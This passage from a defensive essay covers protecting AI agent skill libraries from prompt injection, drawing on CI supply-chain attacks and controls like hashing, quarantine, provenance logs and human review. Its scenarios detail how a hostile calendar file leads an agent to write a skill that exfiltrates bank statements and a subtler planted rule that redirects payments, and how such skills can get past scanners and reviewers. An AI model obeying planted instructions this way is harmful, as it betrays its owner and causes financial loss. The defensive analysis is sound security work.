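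In September GitHub also released rules that let an administrator list who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) describes how a team can now let someone contribute code without letting them run the deployment job. GitHub scheduled a default restriction on pull_request_target, the trigger used in the TanStack attack, to take effect in affected public repositories on November 2.

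The agent equivalent is to limit who can give the agent tasks and what it may open while doing them. This reduces the number of attacks, but an agent that answers the public has to accept material from the public. These limits also do nothing about a harmful skill already in the library.

### Keys that cover every input

SLSA recommends deriving a cache key from all of a build's inputs, including indirect ones such as the packages that each package needs. This prevents builds with different settings from accidentally sharing cache entries.

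An attacker can still save a false result under the correct key, as in the flaw that Nx disclosed, so write limits remain necessary.

The inputs to a skill include the model, its instructions, the task, and every page and older skill the agent read. An owner could hash all of these, but the hash would hardly ever match an earlier one, because two tasks seldom have identical inputs. Even if they did, a model might write a different skill the second time.

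For a library, it is more useful to hash the finished skill. GitHub introduced something comparable for actions, the ready-made steps that workflows reuse from other repositories. A workflow usually refers to an action by a readable label, and whoever controls the action can move the label to new code. With the lockfiles that GitHub (2026) described in October, the workflow keeps its label but runs the exact version that the maintainer locked. The lockfile also covers the actions that an action uses, and administrators can require it (GitHub, 2026).

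A skill library could keep a similar list of approved skills with a hash of each folder, including its scripts and reference documents. If a later task altered a script, the hash would no longer match and the agent would refuse to load the skill. GitHub warns that locking "does not determine whether the dependency itself is safe", and a skill that was already harmful when it was approved would likewise pass the hash check. The hash also covers only the skill's own files, so an unaltered skill can still read a false note from the workspace or download new instructions when it runs.

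### Building the same thing twice

Independent rebuilders can expose a poisoned build by comparing their own copy with the original. SLSA notes that users can also skip the comparison and download the rebuilders' copy, so a fault in the original pipeline never reaches them.

Two builds can produce matching files that are both harmful if someone has tampered with the source code or with a package that both builds download.

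An exact comparison won't work for a skill, but replacing the skill with a rebuilt copy may. The owner gives a new agent only the skill's purpose, for example "list the payments in a bank statement", and none of Monday's material. The owner then keeps the version this agent writes and discards Monday's. An instruction hidden in the stranger's calendar file can't get into the new version unless it is in the statement of purpose.

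Rebuilding a skill loses whatever the original agent had learned. In *SkillsBench*, agents that wrote skills without first attempting the task did worse than agents with no skills. Rebuilding therefore works well for a short script whose output is easy to test, but poorly for a skill refined through weeks of practice.

### What the agent had read

If the owner can't rebuild a skill, the next best thing is to know where it came from. GitHub's *Manage caches in your Actions workflows from Web Interface* (2022) says the list of cache entries shows each entry's size, creation time and last use, but does not mention which job saved it. Several developers who commented on cache-mode asked GitHub to show where a restored entry had come from. One wanted a release's signed record to mark a workflow as "poisoned" if it had read from a cache.

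That last suggestion resembles another policy in Biba's report, called low-water-mark. A program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read. From then on, it can write only at the lower level.

This is the policy an agent needs, because if a record names only the maintainer's agent as the author, a reader can't tell Monday's skill from a harmless one. Knowing who wrote ordinary software tells you a good deal, because the author decided what to write. But with prompt injection, an attacker can decide what an agent writes, and the only trace of the attacker may be in the material the agent read.

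The agent can't be trusted to keep this record, since the stranger's text could include an instruction to leave the file out. SLSA Level 3 addresses the same problem in builds by requiring the build service to produce or check every field of the record where the build's own code can't interfere. For an agent, the software that passes files and web pages to the model would have to log each one before passing it on.

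Such a log can show what the model read but not what influenced it. A skill written after the agent opened a stranger's file might not draw on that file at all, but the software can't reliably determine this, so it has to assign the lower level to everything the agent writes for the rest of the session.

In a hypothetical example, an agent does 1,000 tasks and writes one skill in each. It reads outside material in 400 of them, and in four of those the material is hostile and the attack succeeds. The low level covers all four harmful skills, but also 396 of the 996 harmless ones, so the detection rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is about 40%.

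Reading an older skill counts as reading too. If a later task uses Monday's skill as a model for a new one, the new skill must inherit the low level, even though no stranger was involved that day. Under the low-water-mark policy, low levels spread quickly. If 10% of the skills in a library have a low level and an agent reads five at random per task, the chance that all five are trusted is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The agent would therefore lose its high level in about 41% of tasks just by consulting its library. Biba's strict policy avoids this for sensitive work, because an agent doing a bookkeeping task can't read low-level skills.

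Tracking where text came from fails if the text is labeled wrongly at the start. For example, if the maintainer pastes a stranger's message into the chat window, the software will probably record it as the maintainer's own words.

A signature on a skill shows that whoever held the key approved its files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't correct the skill's label. If the agent holds the key, Monday's harmful skill gets a valid signature, just as TanStack's malicious packages did. A signature is more useful if a reviewer makes it outside any sandbox the agent can reach.

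### Scanners and rare attacks

A scanner could sort new skills before a person looks at them. Published detection rates look high, but harmful skills are rare, so a scanner with even a modest false-alarm rate flags far more harmless skills than harmful ones.

Suppose a company's agents write 200 skills a month, two of them harmful. The code scanner in *EVOMAL* caught 85% of infected skills and wrongly flagged 19% of clean ones. At those rates, it would flag about 39 skills a month, fewer than two of them harmful. A reviewer who has dismissed 20 false alarms may read the next flagged skill less carefully.

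Claude Opus 4.5 did much better when Schmotz and colleagues used it to screen skills, rejecting 95.6% of the tampered ones and 2.9% of the clean ones. It would flag about eight skills a month, and on average a quarter of them would be harmful. If it screened 24 harmful skills over a year and its chance of missing each one were independent, the chance that at least one would get through is 1 − 0.956^24, or about 66%.

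The two figures come from different collections of skills, so they don't show which method is better. Both apply only to an attacker who doesn't adapt, and a one-line change to the harmful code got most infected skills past the *EVOMAL* scanner. A scanner is useful for deciding what to read first, but a passing scan is weak grounds for adding a skill to a library that every task uses.

### Approval before release

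npm now lets projects put a person between the CI job and the public. With staged publishing, which it introduced in May 2026, the job uploads a new version to a waiting area. A maintainer then has to approve it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. GitHub (2026), which owns npm, explains that this separates the credentials used in CI from the power to publish. A stolen CI credential would then get the attacker no further than the waiting area. The control is optional, and it would have made the TanStack attack much harder, because the attacker had code running in the release job but no maintainer's phone.

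A maintainer can create a stage-only token. According to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026), npm rejects any attempt to publish directly with it. Its holder can still move the labels that point users to a particular version. An attacker couldn't publish a new malicious version with the token, but might direct users back to an old one with a known flaw. Skill libraries have a similar gap if an agent can't add an approved skill but can edit descriptions. Agents use descriptions to choose which skill to load, so descriptions need the same protection as the code.

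Skills would go through the same two stages. A new skill would wait in a quarantine folder until a person had read it and added it to the shared library. SLSA gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project where a contractor with access to the code redirected payments to their own account. It suggests that review by two people could have caught the change. A second reviewer would be reasonable for skills that handle money, though excessive for a skill that formats dates.

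Reviewers should approve a skill's scripts separately from its written instructions. Version 12 of npm no longer runs packages' install scripts unless the developer approves them. A library could likewise load a skill's instructions but run each script only after someone approves it. Someone would still need to read the instructions, because an agent following them could run the same commands itself.

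Reviewers don't catch everything. They approved Khan's typo fixes without knowing their purpose, and Wu, Yan and colleagues built pairs of skills in which each step had a plausible reason. The reviewer should at least see the origin record next to the skill. For example, a skill that reads bank statements is suspicious if an agent wrote it while helping a stranger with a calendar file, and the reviewer could see that from the record before opening the script.

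SLSA describes a signed summary in which a trusted checker combines several kinds of evidence and states the result. For a skill, the summary could give the hash of its files, what the agent had read before saving the skill, and who approved it. Later tasks that use the skill would check this summary instead of repeating the whole review.

### Waiting periods and expiry dates

Time can help in two ways. A project can wait before it uses something new, or it can stop using something old.

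Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, now waits until a version has been public for three days before proposing it, except for security fixes. Outsiders spotted the malicious TanStack packages about half an hour after the first appeared, and the unauthorized Cline release was available for about eight hours. With the three-day wait, a project that relied on Dependabot would have skipped both.

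The wait works because security companies and thousands of other users examine new packages in the meantime. It would help with public marketplace skills for the same reason. But a skill that an agent wrote for one owner's private library has no other users, so nobody would know any more about it after three days in quarantine.

GitHub deletes cache entries that have not been used for seven days, so entries in regular use remain. It would be safer for an owner to have each saved skill expire a set time after its last review, however often the agent uses it. The review date also has to be stored with the skill's content, or an agent that uses cache-memory will reset that date with every run.

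Expiry limits how long a harmful skill can do damage but can't prevent its first use. In the earlier example, the agent retrieved a tainted skill in 3% of tasks. To keep the chance that the agent ever uses it below 5%, the skill would have to expire after one task, because the chance reaches 5.9% after two. If every skill expired that quickly, the agent could not reuse skills across tasks, and the library would be no better than having none.

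### Cleaning up after an attack

In December 2024, attackers got into the CI system of Ultralytics, which makes a popular image-recognition library, through a pull request with a malicious branch name. They poisoned the cache, and the project's own release job restored it and built two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. Houwing records that two more malicious versions followed, which the attackers uploaded directly with a publishing token that nobody had revoked. Deleting the cache at that point could not have stopped these uploads, because the attackers no longer needed it.

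Cline made a similar mistake when it removed the agent and the cache but revoked the wrong token. After an attack, an owner therefore has to empty the store and replace every credential that a poisoned run could have read. In June 2026 GitHub added a way for companies to revoke all of one user's credentials at once.

Emptying a build cache is the easy part of recovery, because the next run refills it from the original packages. An owner who empties a skill library loses skills that may be hard to replace. If they delete only the harmful skill they found, the agent's copies of it remain.

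Origin records allow something in between. The owner deletes every skill whose record lists the hostile calendar file, then every skill that the agent wrote after reading a deleted one, and repeats the second step until no more turn up. This also removes copies that the agent has renamed, because the search doesn't rely on names. The method needs complete records from before the attack, and the owner has to delete any skill without a record, as with Depot's unlabeled entries. It can also remove a lot of good work if the agent consulted the harmful skill often.

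### Monday's skill in quarantine

Several of these controls fit together in one design for the maintainer's agent:

1. Each task gets a new workspace, which the system deletes afterwards.
2. The shared library is read-only during tasks, and the agent loads a skill only if its hash is on the approved list.
3. New skills go into a quarantine folder that no task can read, with a log of everything the agent had read.
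4. The maintainer reviews the quarantine folder once a week and either deletes each skill, has a clean agent rewrite it, or promotes it.

On Monday the stranger's calendar file again gets the agent to write a bank-statement reader that sends copies to the stranger. The skill goes into quarantine, and the misleading line the agent wrote in its daily log disappears with the workspace. On Tuesday the agent reconciles the accounts using the skills already in the library. Monday's task has no effect on this work, and so far nobody has had to detect the attack.

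On Friday the maintainer finds the new skill. Its log lists a calendar file from an unknown sender, and its script contacts an unfamiliar server, so the maintainer deletes the skill. The delay would also have kept Tuesday's task from using a good skill written on Monday.

A malicious skill can still get through if it looks right to the reviewer. Suppose the stranger's file leads the agent to write a statement reader that contacts no server and handles every ordinary statement correctly. Its bookkeeping conventions include a rule to treat the bank account printed on an invoice as the supplier's new one if the invoice has a certain style of reference number. The rule seems sensible because suppliers change banks. None of the maintainer's sample documents has such a number, so the tests pass. The maintainer then promotes the skill to the approved list, which protects it from being changed.

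A month later the stranger sends an invoice that uses a supplier's name and that kind of reference number, and the agent prepares a payment to the stranger's account. Lin and colleagues' experiments with planted rules make this plausible.

If the maintainer refused to promote any bookkeeping skill that the agent wrote after reading a stranger's file, the rule would exclude nearly everything the agent learns from real bookkeeping, because invoices also come from outside. The maintainer could instead call the supplier, on a number already on file, before any payment to a new account. This safeguard is less restrictive and doesn't depend on the library.
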